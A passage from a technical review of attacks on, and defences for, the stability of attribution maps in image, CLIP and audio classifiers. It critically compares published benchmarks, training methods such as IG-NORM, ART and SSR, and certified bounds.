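R2ET is one of several training methods meant to keep attribution maps stable, and researchers usually test such methods by attacking the trained network. *Robust Attribution Regularization*, by Chen and colleagues (not the R2ET team), set the pattern by attacking Integrated Gradients maps with the method of Ghorbani's team and reporting top-k intersection and Kendall's correlation. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (Singh, Kumari and colleagues, 2019) reused its attack settings, and *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian, 2020) ran the same kind of attack. Wang and colleagues added the manipulate attack in 2020.

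### Penalising attribution of the loss

Most of these methods build on adversarial training, which makes predictions robust. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, adversarial training searches within the budget for the altered image $x'$ that raises the classification loss $\ell$ the most. The network is then trained on $x'$ instead of $x$.

Chen and colleagues' first objective, IG-NORM, keeps the loss on the original image and adds a penalty:

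$$\ell(x, y) + \lambda \max_{x'} \big\| \mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x, x') \big\|_1$$

Here $\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x, x')$ is Integrated Gradients applied to the loss, with the original image as the baseline and the altered image as the end point. It gives each pixel a score for its share of the change in the loss, and the penalty is the sum of the scores' absolute values. If one pixel raises the loss by 5 and another lowers it by 5, the loss stays the same, so adversarial training does not penalise the alteration, but the IG-NORM penalty is 10. If the penalty summed the scores themselves and $\lambda = 1$, the objective would be ordinary adversarial training, because the scores add up to the change in the loss. The second objective, IG-SUM-NORM, adds the penalty to the loss on the altered image.

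Sarkar and colleagues equate $\mathrm{IG}(x, x')$ with the change in the map that a user sees, but the two can be very different. For example, a two-pixel network could compute $\max(x_1, x_2)$, with its output used in place of the loss. When the image changes from $(0.51, 0.49)$ to $(0.49, 0.51)$, the usual map with a black baseline changes from $(0.51, 0)$ to $(0, 0.51)$, a total change of 1.02. Integrated Gradients from the first image to the second gives $(-0.01, 0.01)$, a total of 0.02. The penalty is small whenever the gradients near the image are small, so it may work mainly by shrinking gradients. Chen and colleagues themselves show that the penalty becomes an older penalty on gradient size under the crudest approximation of the integral.

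The objective is also hard to optimise. When training on MNIST stopped, the loss was about 1 but the attribution term was still between 10 and 20. Chen and colleagues found that training became very unstable as networks got deeper.

### Aligning the gradient with the image

Singh and colleagues' method, ART, trains the network so that its gradient map looks like the image. If $g(x)$ is the gradient map for the correct class, the triangle inequality gives

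$$\|g(x + \delta) - g(x)\| \le 2 \max_{\delta'} \big\| g(x + \delta') - (x + \delta') \big\| + \epsilon$$

If each gradient is close to its own image, and the images are close to each other, then the gradients must be close too. The training loss pulls the correct class's gradient towards the image and pushes away the gradient of the highest-scoring wrong class, $i^*$:

$$\log\Big(1 + \exp\big(d(g^y, x) - d(g^{i^*}, x)\big)\Big)$$

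Here $d$ is cosine distance. Before each update, three attack steps look for an altered image that makes this loss large.

The inequality is weak as stated. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values around 0.5 has a length of about 28. If the gradient has length 1, the right-hand side is at least 54, but two gradients of length 1 can differ by at most 2. The argument works better if images and gradients are scaled to length 1, which also fits the cosine distance. Even then, the cosine similarity must be above about 0.875 for the inequality to guarantee that the two gradients are within 60 degrees of each other.

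Sarkar and colleagues point out that matching the gradient to the image moves attribution away from the object if the object is darker than its surroundings or something bright appears elsewhere in the picture. Their method instead concentrates the correct class's map on a few pixels and spreads the runner-up class's map evenly. It also penalises changes in attribution more heavily on pixels that mattered more to begin with. They report improvements of about 3 to 9 per cent over earlier methods.

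The table gives the percentage of top pixels that survived the attack on Integrated Gradients.

| Source and dataset | Natural | Adversarial | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM | ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, MNIST | 46.6 | 62.6 | 71.4 | 72.5 | |
| Same, Fashion-MNIST | 39.0 | 46.1 | 59.2 | 72.1 | |
| Same, GTSRB | 54.2 | 68.9 | 74.8 | 74.0 | |
| Same, Flower | 8.1 | 55.9 | 64.7 | 66.3 | |
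| Singh and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 40.3 | 69.0 | | | 92.9 |
| Same, SVHN (house numbers) | 60.4 | 39.7 | | | 61.4 |
| Same, GTSRB | 68.7 | 86.1 | | | 92.0 |
| Same, Flower | 38.2 | 80.8 | | | 79.8 |

Networks trained with IG-SUM-NORM were 1 to 5 percentage points less accurate than naturally trained ones. Chen and colleagues' claim that their networks consistently have more stable maps than adversarially trained ones holds for top-k intersection. By Kendall's correlation, however, IG-NORM did slightly worse than adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST and Flower.

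Singh and colleagues print Chen's GTSRB and Flower results next to their own. ART looks far better than IG-NORM in this comparison, but part of the gap comes from the network, because Singh's naturally trained Flower network already kept 38 per cent of its top pixels, compared with 8 per cent for Chen's. ART does no better by this measure than adversarial training on Singh's own Flower network. On SVHN, adversarial training made the top pixels much less stable than natural training did.

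### Penalising curvature

Wang and colleagues' method, Smooth Surface Regularization or SSR, penalises the largest eigenvalue $\xi_{\max}$ of the Hessian:

$$\ell(x, y) + \beta s \, \xi_{\max}$$

The number $s$ brings the penalty to the same scale as the loss, and $\beta$ sets its weight. A ReLU network's class scores have no useful second derivatives, so Wang and colleagues penalise the Hessian of the classification loss instead, using a formula that needs only first derivatives:

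$$\tilde{H} = W \big( \mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top \big) W^\top$$

The columns of $W$ are the gradients of the class scores, and $p$ contains the class probabilities. For CIFAR-10, a program can get the largest eigenvalue from a 10 × 10 matrix instead of a 3,072 × 3,072 one, so SSR takes fairly little compute.

The formula leaves out the kinks in the network, where the gradient map jumps. The network can also reduce the penalty just by becoming more confident. With two classes, the largest eigenvalue of the middle matrix is $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.002 when $p$ is 0.999. A very confident network could therefore have a tiny penalty and an unstable map. Attacks are needed to test whether SSR helps in practice.

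### Four ways of training, two attacks

Wang and colleagues ran both attacks on four CIFAR-10 networks, each trained differently. As before, the scores combine four budgets, so a perfect intersection or rank correlation is 3. Lower is better for the centre shift and cosine distance.

| Attribution method and measure | Attack | Natural | SSR | Adversarial | IG-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time per epoch (hours) | | not given | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
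| Training accuracy | | not given | 81.2% | 82.9% | 49.5% |
| Gradient × input, top-k intersection | top-k | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 1.55 |
| | manipulate | 0.49 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 2.56 |
| Gradient × input, rank correlation | top-k | 1.85 | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.75 |
| | manipulate | 1.82 | 2.24 | 2.15 | 2.91 |
| Gradient × input, centre shift | top-k | 2.93 | 2.54 | 3.09 | 1.25 |
| | manipulate | 2.93 | 2.25 | 4.76 | 1.51 |
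| Gradient × input, cosine distance | top-k | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| | manipulate | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Integrated Gradients, top-k intersection | top-k | 0.84 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.99 |
| | manipulate | 0.81 | 1.18 | 1.67 | 2.74 |
| Integrated Gradients, cosine distance | top-k | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| | manipulate | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| SmoothGrad, top-k intersection | top-k | 0.75 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 1.70 |
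| | manipulate | 0.85 | 1.26 | 1.14 | 2.15 |

IG-NORM has by far the most stable maps, but its network misclassified half of its training images. Wang and colleagues had meant to keep the networks' accuracies equal, but they found IG-NORM sensitive to the initial weights and slow to converge, and they report the best of several attempts. A network that has learned little may have stable maps because its output hardly depends on the images, so IG-NORM's stability scores can't be compared with those of networks that are right about 80 per cent of the time. Chen's networks lost only a few points of accuracy, which suggests that the difficulty of training, rather than the penalty itself, caused IG-NORM's low accuracy.

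SSR improved on natural training by every measure in the table, under both attacks. The gain in intersection was modest, from 17 to 23 per cent of the top 20 pixels for gradient times input under the top-k attack. Raising $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.9 cut training accuracy from 81 to 62 per cent and did not reliably make the maps more stable.

### Where the two attacks disagree

For gradient times input, whether adversarial training looks better or worse than natural training depends on the attack. It looks worse under the top-k attack, with an intersection of 0.43 against 0.51, but twice as good under the manipulate attack, with 1.04 against 0.49.

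The other measures give mixed results. The adversarially trained network did better than the natural network on rank correlation and cosine distance under both attacks, but its centre of mass moved further under both, and 62 per cent further under the manipulate attack. Under that attack, more of its top 20 pixels stayed in place, while the weaker attribution on the other 1,004 pixels moved.

One possible reason for the disagreement is that a smoother network shortens the manipulate attack's steps but not the top-k attack's, assuming Wang and colleagues scaled the manipulate attack's steps by the gradient, as in its original version. Fifty of these shorter steps may not move the input far. This would fit the intersection scores for SSR and IG-NORM, which are also higher under the manipulate attack, but it doesn't explain why the centre moved so far.

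When two attacks disagree, the one that did more damage is better evidence of what an attacker can do. By that rule, adversarial training did not protect the top pixels of gradient times input in this experiment. But the experiment was hardly a fair test of adversarial training, because the network learned from images that were practically unaltered. Wang and colleagues trained on pixel values from 0 to 255 and limited the training attack to a Euclidean distance of 0.25 on that scale, or 0.0045 per value when spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The smallest budget in their tests, 2 per value, allows a distance of 111. The network's difference from the natural network may therefore come partly from chance or from how long each one trained. Wang and colleagues mention that adversarial training gives much more stable maps when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

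Singh and colleagues trained with a budget of 8/255 per value and got the opposite result. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network kept 69 per cent of the top pixels in its Integrated Gradients maps under the Ghorbani team's attack, but only 32 per cent under the manipulate attack. Wang's network kept 34 and 56 per cent respectively, and ART kept 93 and 71 per cent. Neither attack is always the harder test, so a researcher should run both and keep the worse result for each image.

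### Does adversarial training help on large images?

Kamath and colleagues find that adversarially trained networks have more stable maps on smaller datasets but not on larger ones. Wang and colleagues find a large advantage on ImageNet, using a ready-made ResNet-50 trained against attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8. Under the top-k attack, gradient times input kept an average of 74 per cent of its top 1,000 pixels, compared with 24 per cent for the naturally trained network. The manipulate attack gave almost the same result. Integrated Gradients kept 85 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the naturally trained network.

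Wang and colleagues ran a much shorter search, which may explain part of this conflict. If a short search works less well on a smoother network, the adversarially trained network would look more stable than it is. One could test this by attacking both ImageNet networks with more and more steps until the scores stop falling.

Adversarial training also costs accuracy. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, from March 2026, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi try to improve it by blurring the network's internal feature maps. After the first block of layers, they add a smoothed copy of the feature map $A$ to the original:

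$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1 \times 1}\big(\mathcal{G}_\sigma(A)\big)$$

$\mathcal{G}_\sigma$ is a Gaussian blur, and the convolution mixes the channels. The evaluation uses Relative Output Stability (ROS), which compares the change in the map with the change in the network's output; lower values are better.

| Dataset | Measure | Natural | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
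| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | ROS, gradient map | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | ROS, gradient map | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| | ROS, gradient map | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

The maps of adversarially trained networks changed less under random noise, and blurring made them even more stable. But adversarial training worsened ROS, and blurring only partly offset this. The worse ROS may result from how it is calculated rather than from less stable maps. ROS divides the change in the map by the change in the output. Adversarial training makes the output change less, so the ratio can rise even if the map changes no more than before.

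In a study with 65 graduate students, 58 per cent found the maps from the blurred network the most comprehensible, 27 per cent chose those from ordinary adversarial training, and 15 per cent chose those from natural training. The main experiments add random noise to the images and don't include the top-k or manipulate attack, so they don't measure how stable these maps are in the worst case.

### Why surviving an attack is weak evidence

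An attack finds an image within the budget that moves the map by a certain amount, but another image may move it further. If 70 per cent of the top pixels remain among the top pixels after an attack, the worst case is 70 per cent or lower, so the result is an upper bound on the map's robustness.

A defence can widen this gap by making the search harder without making the map more stable. Rounding does this when it stops the attack on the two-pixel network with $\beta = 1000$.

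Singh and colleagues looked for this kind of failure. They raised the number of steps in an ordinary adversarial attack from 40 to 500, and the accuracy of ART stayed at about 37 per cent. Under an attack that needs no gradients, it was 45 per cent. These checks are sensible, but they test only the predicted label. An attack on the map uses second derivatives, which can vanish even when the first derivatives do not, so the map needs its own checks. A researcher can add steps, start from several random points, start from the image that another attack found, or search without gradients. A researcher can also raise the limit on how much the attacker may change the image. If the map stays the same even when visible changes are allowed, the search is probably broken.

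The attack must also target the map the user will see, including any smoothing. For the two-pixel network at $(0.60, 0.40)$ with a budget of 0.08, the first pixel always remains larger, so no attack can move the gradient map from $(1, 0)$. But the SmoothGrad map with $\sigma = 0.1$ changes from $(0.92, 0.08)$ at the start to $(0.61, 0.39)$ at $(0.52, 0.48)$. Someone who attacked only the plain gradient map would find no change and might conclude that SmoothGrad is stable here too.

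To attack SmoothGrad properly, the attacker computes the average over noisy copies at every step and differentiates that average. A top-k or manipulate attack on a network with blurred feature maps has to differentiate through the blur, as Bhusal and colleagues do when they generate altered images to train theirs.

### An upper bound that attacks can break

A certificate avoids the search by proving that no image within a given distance can change the map by more than a given amount. Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, give a formula for such a limit. If the map $I$ is a linear function of the image nearby, then for every change $\delta$ of Euclidean length at most $\epsilon$,

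$$\|I(x + \delta) - I(x)\|_2 \le \xi_{\max} \, \epsilon$$

Here $\xi_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of the matrix of the map's derivatives, which for a gradient map is the Hessian. The map changes most when the image moves along a direction $v$ or its opposite, $-v$. Requiring the label to stay the same does not lower the bound if the only competitor is the runner-up class. In the linear approximation, this requirement rules out at most one side of a plane that does not pass through the original image, so at least one of $v$ and $-v$ is still allowed.

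For a limit on each pixel value, Wang and Kong use

$$\epsilon \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} |P_{ij}|}, \qquad P = H H^\top$$

where $H$ is the matrix of the map's derivatives.

Both formulas assume that the map is linear, so their bounds can be too low. In the two-pixel network with $\beta = 50$, both give a bound of 0.56 for moving each pixel by 0.02 from $(0.51, 0.49)$, but the attack from the earlier sections changes the softplus map by 0.65. For the original ReLU network, the bound is 0 and the map changes by 1.41.

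Wang and Kong propose correcting the bound by moving the image the full distance along $v$ and measuring how much the map changes. If the change exceeds the bound, they raise the bound. This helps only if they happen to pick the right direction, because the calculation that gives $v$ could equally give $-v$. In the two-pixel example, one direction raises the bound to 0.65 and the other leaves it at 0.56. The corrected bound is a better estimate, but it still doesn't guarantee that the map can't change more.

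They tested their bounds against over 10 million attacks. With a limit on Euclidean distance, up to 6.2 per cent of the attacked maps exceeded the uncorrected bound on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and up to 0.42 per cent on CIFAR-10. These were ordinary adversarial attacks, which do not try to change the map, so attacks on the map might exceed the bound more often.

No map exceeded the bound under a 200-step top-k attack with a per-pixel limit. The table gives average results for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.1 on the 0–1 scale.

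| Training | Change found by attack | Bound | Angle found by attack | Bound on angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.41 | 0.76 | 27° | 45° |
| IG-NORM | 0.20 | 0.48 | 22° | 35° |
| ART | 0.31 | 0.67 | 31° | 36° |

If the bound holds, the true worst case lies between the attack's result and the bound. The two angles are 5 degrees apart for ART and 18 degrees apart for the adversarially trained network. Either a weak attack or a loose bound could explain the larger gap.

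The attack was probably weaker than it could have been. Wang and Kong ran it 20 times per image but averaged the results, although the worst case depends on the largest one. They also set $k$ to 1,000 on CIFAR-10, which is about a third of the 3,072 pixel values, or nearly all of the 1,024 pixels if the attack counts pixels. This left little room to move attribution out of the top $k$.

The paper cites the smallest gap between an attack and its bound, sometimes only 0.0001, as evidence that the bounds are tight. That gap describes a single image, and the averages can be much further apart. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under the Euclidean limit, the average change was 0.04 and the average bound was 0.25.

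### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing can give a guarantee without assuming that the map is linear. Researchers first developed it for predictions. A program adds Gaussian noise to the image many times and returns the class that the network predicts most often. If the most common class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, the answer cannot change within the Euclidean distance

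$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The program estimates the probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9 per cent.

An attribution map is harder to certify than a single label because it has thousands of continuous scores. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes an earlier bound as too loose to be meaningful for maps. For example, suppose the noise is uniform within 4 of each pixel value on the 0–255 scale, and someone changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01. Only about 2 per cent of the possible noisy copies of the original image are also possible noisy copies of the altered one. An argument that relies on this overlap can guarantee almost nothing about how similar the maps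 averaged over each image's noisy copies are, although the two images are practically identical.

The 2024 paper instead treats the problem as one of optimisation for maps smoothed with uniform noise, and certifies them against changes of limited Euclidean length. In 2020, Wang and colleagues had already mentioned Sparsified SmoothGrad, a certified version of SmoothGrad by Levine, Singla and Feizi. The 2024 paper nevertheless says that no valid certificates for maps from randomised smoothing existed before.

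*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) treats the map as a segmentation, giving each pixel a label such as "important" or "unimportant", and certifies each pixel separately. A physician could then see which highlighted pixels are certain to stay highlighted, while a bound on the whole map would not show where the map might change.

Suppose the noise has $\sigma = 0.25$ and a pixel is "important" in 90 per cent of the noisy copies. The formula gives a radius of 0.32. For a 224 × 224 colour image, this covers a change of 8/255 to about 100 of the 150,528 pixel values, or a change of 0.2/255 to all of them. The usual budget of 8/255 for every pixel value allows a distance of 12, nearly 40 times the certified radius. The image also has 50,176 pixels, so with 99.9 per cent confidence for each, about 50 certificates could be wrong by chance unless the program corrects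 for the number of pixels.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed labels, so an attack that tests it has to recompute those labels from noisy copies of the image. An attack that changes a certified label within the radius indicates a statistical error or a bug in the program. Attacks beyond the radius show how conservative the certificate is. If the smallest successful attack on the pixel in this example moves the image by 0.5, the label's true limit lies between the certified radius of 0.32 and 0.5.

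## Transfer between methods, and attackers who know less about the model

The top-k and manipulate attacks both differentiate the attribution map, which normally requires the network's weights. An attacker without the weights can alter an image using a method or model they can differentiate, and hope the change also works on the target. They can also search for a change by querying the target system many times, or mix in parts of other images without searching.

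### From the gradient map to other methods

Wang and colleagues altered 200 ImageNet photographs by attacking only gradient times input on a naturally trained ResNet-50, then computed maps of these photographs with three other methods. In one example, a manipulate attack with a budget of 4 also visibly changed the Integrated Gradients map. The table gives the results for the mass-centre attack. The scores again combine budgets from 2 to 16, so a perfect intersection or rank correlation is 3.

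| Measure | Gradient × input (attacked) | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Uniform Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k intersection | 0.71 | 1.01 | 1.44 | 1.54 |
| Rank correlation | 1.73 | 1.87 | 2.12 | 2.17 |
| Shift in centre of mass | 24.41 | 17.34 | 8.99 | 5.09 |
| Cosine distance | 1.01 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Integrated Gradients kept 34 per cent of its top 1,000 pixels on average, SmoothGrad 48 per cent and Uniform Gradient 51 per cent. When Wang and colleagues attacked each method directly, the figures were almost the same, at 34 to 35, 46 to 48 and 50 to 51 per cent.

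If the attack transfers this well, an attacker can save a lot of computation by targeting the gradient map, because each step takes one set of derivatives instead of the 50 needed for Integrated Gradients. But the figures may agree only because 50 attack steps do little more damage than random noise, whichever method the attacker targets. Adding random noise to the same 200 photographs would show how much of the damage comes from the attack's direction.

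The shift in the centre of mass is better evidence of real transfer. The transferred attack moved the centre of the Integrated Gradients map by 17.34, compared with about 14 for the direct top-k and manipulate attacks. Random noise mostly doesn't change a map's overall shape, so it probably wouldn't move the centre this far.

### Why the smoothed maps changed less

A gradient map depends on the derivatives at a single point, so an attacker only has to find a nearby point with different derivatives. SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient average gradients over noisy copies of the input, which turns jumps in the derivatives into gradual changes. On ImageNet, this noise was stronger than the largest perturbation the attacker was allowed.

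Integrated Gradients also averages gradients, but only along the line from a baseline to the image. Wang and colleagues point out that two nearby images can lie on opposite sides of a ridge in the network's output, so their lines can pass through regions with very different gradients.

The two-pixel network that computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has such a ridge where the pixels are equal. With a black baseline, the lines to $(0.51, 0.49)$ and $(0.49, 0.51)$ stay on opposite sides of the ridge, so the Integrated Gradients map flips from $(0.51, 0)$ to $(0, 0.51)$. If the baseline is $(0.3, 0.1)$ instead, the line to $(0.49, 0.51)$ crosses the ridge only after 91 per cent of its length. The map then changes from $(0.21, 0)$ to about $(0.17, 0.04)$, and the first pixel still ranks first. Whether an attack on the gradient map also works on Integrated Gradients can thus depend on the baseline.

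Wang and colleagues conclude that models with smoother geometry are less vulnerable to transferred attacks. But they smoothed the maps of one network rather than comparing smoother networks with rougher ones. The smoothed maps also changed less under direct attack, so their advantage isn't specific to transferred attacks.

A transferred attack can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Gan and colleagues attacked class activation maps, which show where the last convolutional layer responds to a class. They first changed the label, then matched the map to a target. The unsmoothed maps ended up 0.09 from their targets per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Smoothed maps of the same images were 0.28 away, but the distance fell to 0.17 when the attacker knew about the smoothing and optimised against it.

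### Replacing the gradient with queries

In *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022) carried out the manipulate attack without access to the network's weights or gradients. Their attacker submits many images, sees the class probabilities and attribution map for each, and uses them to estimate which changes lower the loss. The loss has the same two terms as in the original attack.

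The experiments used 100 image pairs for each combination of network, dataset and attribution method, with up to 50,000 queries per attack. The table gives average squared errors for VGG-16 on ImageNet.

| Queries | Distance from target map | Change in output | Change in image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1.2 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | $7.9 \times 10^{-10}$ | $5.6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.033 |

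The label never changed. The extra 40,000 queries reduced the map error by a third but more than tripled the image error. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an image error of 0.033 means a typical change of 46 on the 0–255 scale, which is easy to see. If the researchers measured the error after the usual standardisation of pixel values, the typical change is only about 10.

The map error is harder to interpret, because on ImageNet even a poor match can have an error this small. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues observed that a smaller distance did not always make the attack look more convincing, though their examples do show maps that resemble the targets.

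The attack needs a system that returns a full explanation map with every prediction and accepts tens of thousands of nearly identical images. Limiting queries would make the attack harder, although in many runs the map stopped improving after about 25,000 queries.

### One step, using another image

In the attack from *eXIAA* (November 2025), the attacker takes features with high attribution from an image of the runner-up class and blends them faintly into the original image, without any search. The attacker needs the network's predictions and attribution maps, plus a collection of other images.

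The attacker tries to make the new map as different as possible from the old one. With no target map, the objective is closer to the top-k attack's than to the manipulate attack's, although it counts changes to every pixel's score. The attacker also wants the confidence to stay about the same, but the single step does not enforce this.

The blending weight ranged from 3 to 15 per cent. At 3 per cent, a pixel value can change by at most about 8 on the 0–255 scale, which matches a common budget in the older experiments. At 15 per cent, it can change by up to 38. The results in the table use 10 per cent of the other image's positive features and a blending weight of 3 per cent. DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT maps over several reference images, and ViT-B16 is a vision transformer.

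| Attribution method | Network | Change in map: attack | Change in map: noise | Change in confidence: attack | Change in confidence: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | ResNet-18 | 48.9% | 40.1% | 1.09 points | 0.43 points |
| | ViT-B16 | 49.8% | 23.6% | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Integrated Gradients | ResNet-18 | 40.7% | 38.7% | 1.04 | 0.43 |
| | ViT-B16 | 37.9% | 13.1% | 1.13 | 0.18 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | ResNet-18 | 37.6% | 35.4% | 1.06 | 0.43 |
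| | ViT-B16 | 71.9% | 31.5% | 1.08 | 0.18 |

The change in the map is the sum of the absolute differences between the two maps, divided by the total attribution in the original. It can exceed 100 per cent, and merely rescaling the map counts as a change.

*eXIAA* describes the attack as significantly better than Gaussian noise at the same weight, which is true for the transformer, but the two are close on ResNet-18. With only 1 per cent of the features, noise changed the ResNet-18 maps more than the attack at every weight, for both Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP.

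The attack also moves the prediction more than noise does. For Integrated Gradients on ResNet-18, noise that altered more of the image changed the confidence by 1.04 points, as the attack did, but changed the map by 56 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the attack. On the transformer, noise that changed the confidence by 1.11 points changed the map by 50 per cent, while the attack changed them by 1.13 points and 38 per cent. Plain noise could therefore change the map more than the attack did for a similar change in confidence. The strongest version of the attack changed the confidence by about 17 points on average, which is hard to reconcile with an unchanged prediction.

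### Vision-language models

Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked CLIP, a family of models that match images with text and classify an image by comparing it with a short text for each class. Comparing each small patch of the image with a text can help explain the result, using a map of similarities instead of derivatives. Their attack, X-Shift, tries to make patches resemble a text the attacker chose, such as "ground", while the whole image still matches "bench".

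Babadi and Karimipour call this a grey-box attack and write at one point that it requires no access to the model's parameters or architecture. But their search follows the gradient through the model, so the attacker needs much the same knowledge as in the top-k attack. The attacker doesn't know the training data, but the top-k attack doesn't use it either.

The objective raises the similarity between the chosen text and the K patches that best match it, and lowers the similarity for the other patches. This makes it closer to the target-region attack than to the manipulate attack, except that the attacker chooses a concept instead of a region. The idea of a penalty on the output comes from the manipulate attack.

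They compare the sets of top patches before and after the attack by dividing the number of patches in both sets by the number in at least one of them. An overlap of $J$ corresponds to a top-k intersection of $2J/(1+J)$. After this conversion, about 62 to 71 per cent of the top patches remained in the top set on ImageNet, 71 to 76 per cent on the photograph collection MS-COCO, and 84 to 93 per cent on Flickr30k, another photograph collection.

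In this study, only the tests of transfer between models involve an attacker who lacks access to the target model. The next table shows roughly what percentage of the top patches stayed in place when the attacker made the change on one version of CLIP and tested it on another.

| Made on | Tested on ViT-L/14 | Tested on ViT-B/16 | Tested on ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 64 | 88 | 92 |
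| ViT-B/16 | 81 | 61 | 83 |
| ViT-B/32 | 77 | 74 | 73 |

Changes made on ViT-L/14 had little effect on the other two models. Those made on ViT-B/32 worked almost equally well on all three models, but they affected ViT-B/32 less than the changes made on each of the other models affected that model. As with the transfer experiment on ImageNet, a comparison with random noise would help separate real transfer from the other models' general sensitivity.

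The evidence that the attacker controls the map is weaker than the example images suggest. When Babadi and Karimipour removed the loss term meant to change the map and kept only those meant to preserve the prediction and separate the patches, 84 per cent of the top patches stayed in place, compared with 88 per cent with the full loss. The map therefore changed more without that term. They take these numbers as proof that the term is necessary, although they define a lower overlap as a stronger attack. Similarity to the chosen text rose with the full loss, but only from 0.236 to 0.241.

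Their measure of the prediction also needs careful interpretation. On ImageNet, the largest change in any class probability was 0.004 for two of the three models, but in a separate comparison, ordinary adversarial attacks changed the label while moving the probabilities by only 0.0014 to 0.0061. The probabilities were probably spread so evenly over the classes that a tiny change could decide the label. The comparison itself is more convincing because, with a limit of 4/255 per pixel value, X-Shift kept the label in both cases and moved the probabilities by 0.0003.

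### Audio deepfake detectors

*The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski, 2026) applies the attack to audio instead of images. The study used 100 recordings and three networks that distinguish real songs from synthetic ones. Layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM (a gradient-based form of class activation mapping) produced the maps, which show which times and frequencies mattered. The attacker has full access to the model and differentiates the map, so the study tests a new kind of input, not a less informed attacker.

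The paper's own attack on music classifiers makes the new map as dissimilar as possible from the original by cosine similarity. Like the distance attack on images, it does not aim for a particular map. It adds one penalty when the predicted class is close to changing and another for noise that a listener could hear. A loud sound can mask a quieter one at a similar frequency, so the permitted noise depends on the recording, unlike a fixed limit on the change to each pixel value. Dense rock and electronic music left more room for inaudible changes than classical or acoustic music with frequent silences.

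On PESQ, a measure of audio quality that goes up to 4.5, this attack had median scores of 3.8 to 4.4. A version of X-Shift that moves attribution to a chosen region had medians of 3.7 to 3.9, and a standard attack that ignores audibility had medians of about 2.8.

To measure success, Kitłowski and colleagues combine the change in the map with the quality of the sound:

$$\Big(1 - \frac{C + T}{2}\Big) \times Q$$

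Here $C$ is the cosine similarity of the two maps, $T$ is their top-10 overlap and $Q$ is the audio quality from 0 to 1. The score is zero if the label changes. The paper reports rankings based on this score rather than the changes themselves. AST, a transformer, was the easiest of the three networks to attack, with a mean rank of 3.0 out of 9. SpecTTTra, another transformer, was the hardest, with a mean rank of 7.8.

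Their own attack ranked slightly ahead of the standard one, at 4.2 compared with 5.0, but it didn't necessarily change the maps more, because the score multiplies map change by quality. An attack with a map change of 0.5 and a quality of 0.9 scores 0.45, while one with a map change of 0.8 and a quality of 0.5 scores only 0.40. The label condition also doesn't show how far the confidence moved.

### Comparing these results with the older benchmarks

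The transfer experiment by Wang and colleagues is the easiest to compare, because it uses the same network design, budgets and measures as their direct attacks on ImageNet. It differs only in using the mass-centre attack and 200 images instead of 1,000.

The query attack by Vitrack Tamam and colleagues can be compared with the original manipulate attack on VGG-16, since both use the same loss and the same weights for ImageNet. Both had map errors of about $10^{-9}$ or less, but the original attack's image errors were mostly below 0.001, compared with 0.033 for the query attack. If the pixel scales match, the attacker without gradients needed a much more visible change to the image.

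Only the size of the image change in *eXIAA* can be related to the older budgets. The paper's percentages can't be converted into top-k intersections because they depend on the size of the scores, not their order. Anyone with the saved maps could calculate the intersections directly.

The overlaps for CLIP can be converted, and the limit of 4/255 is one of the older budgets, but keeping 65 per cent of the top patches is not equivalent to keeping 65 per cent of the top pixels. A patch covers hundreds of pixels, so attribution can move a long way inside it without changing the score. The audio rankings compare nine combinations of network and attack only with each other, so they have no counterpart in the image benchmarks.
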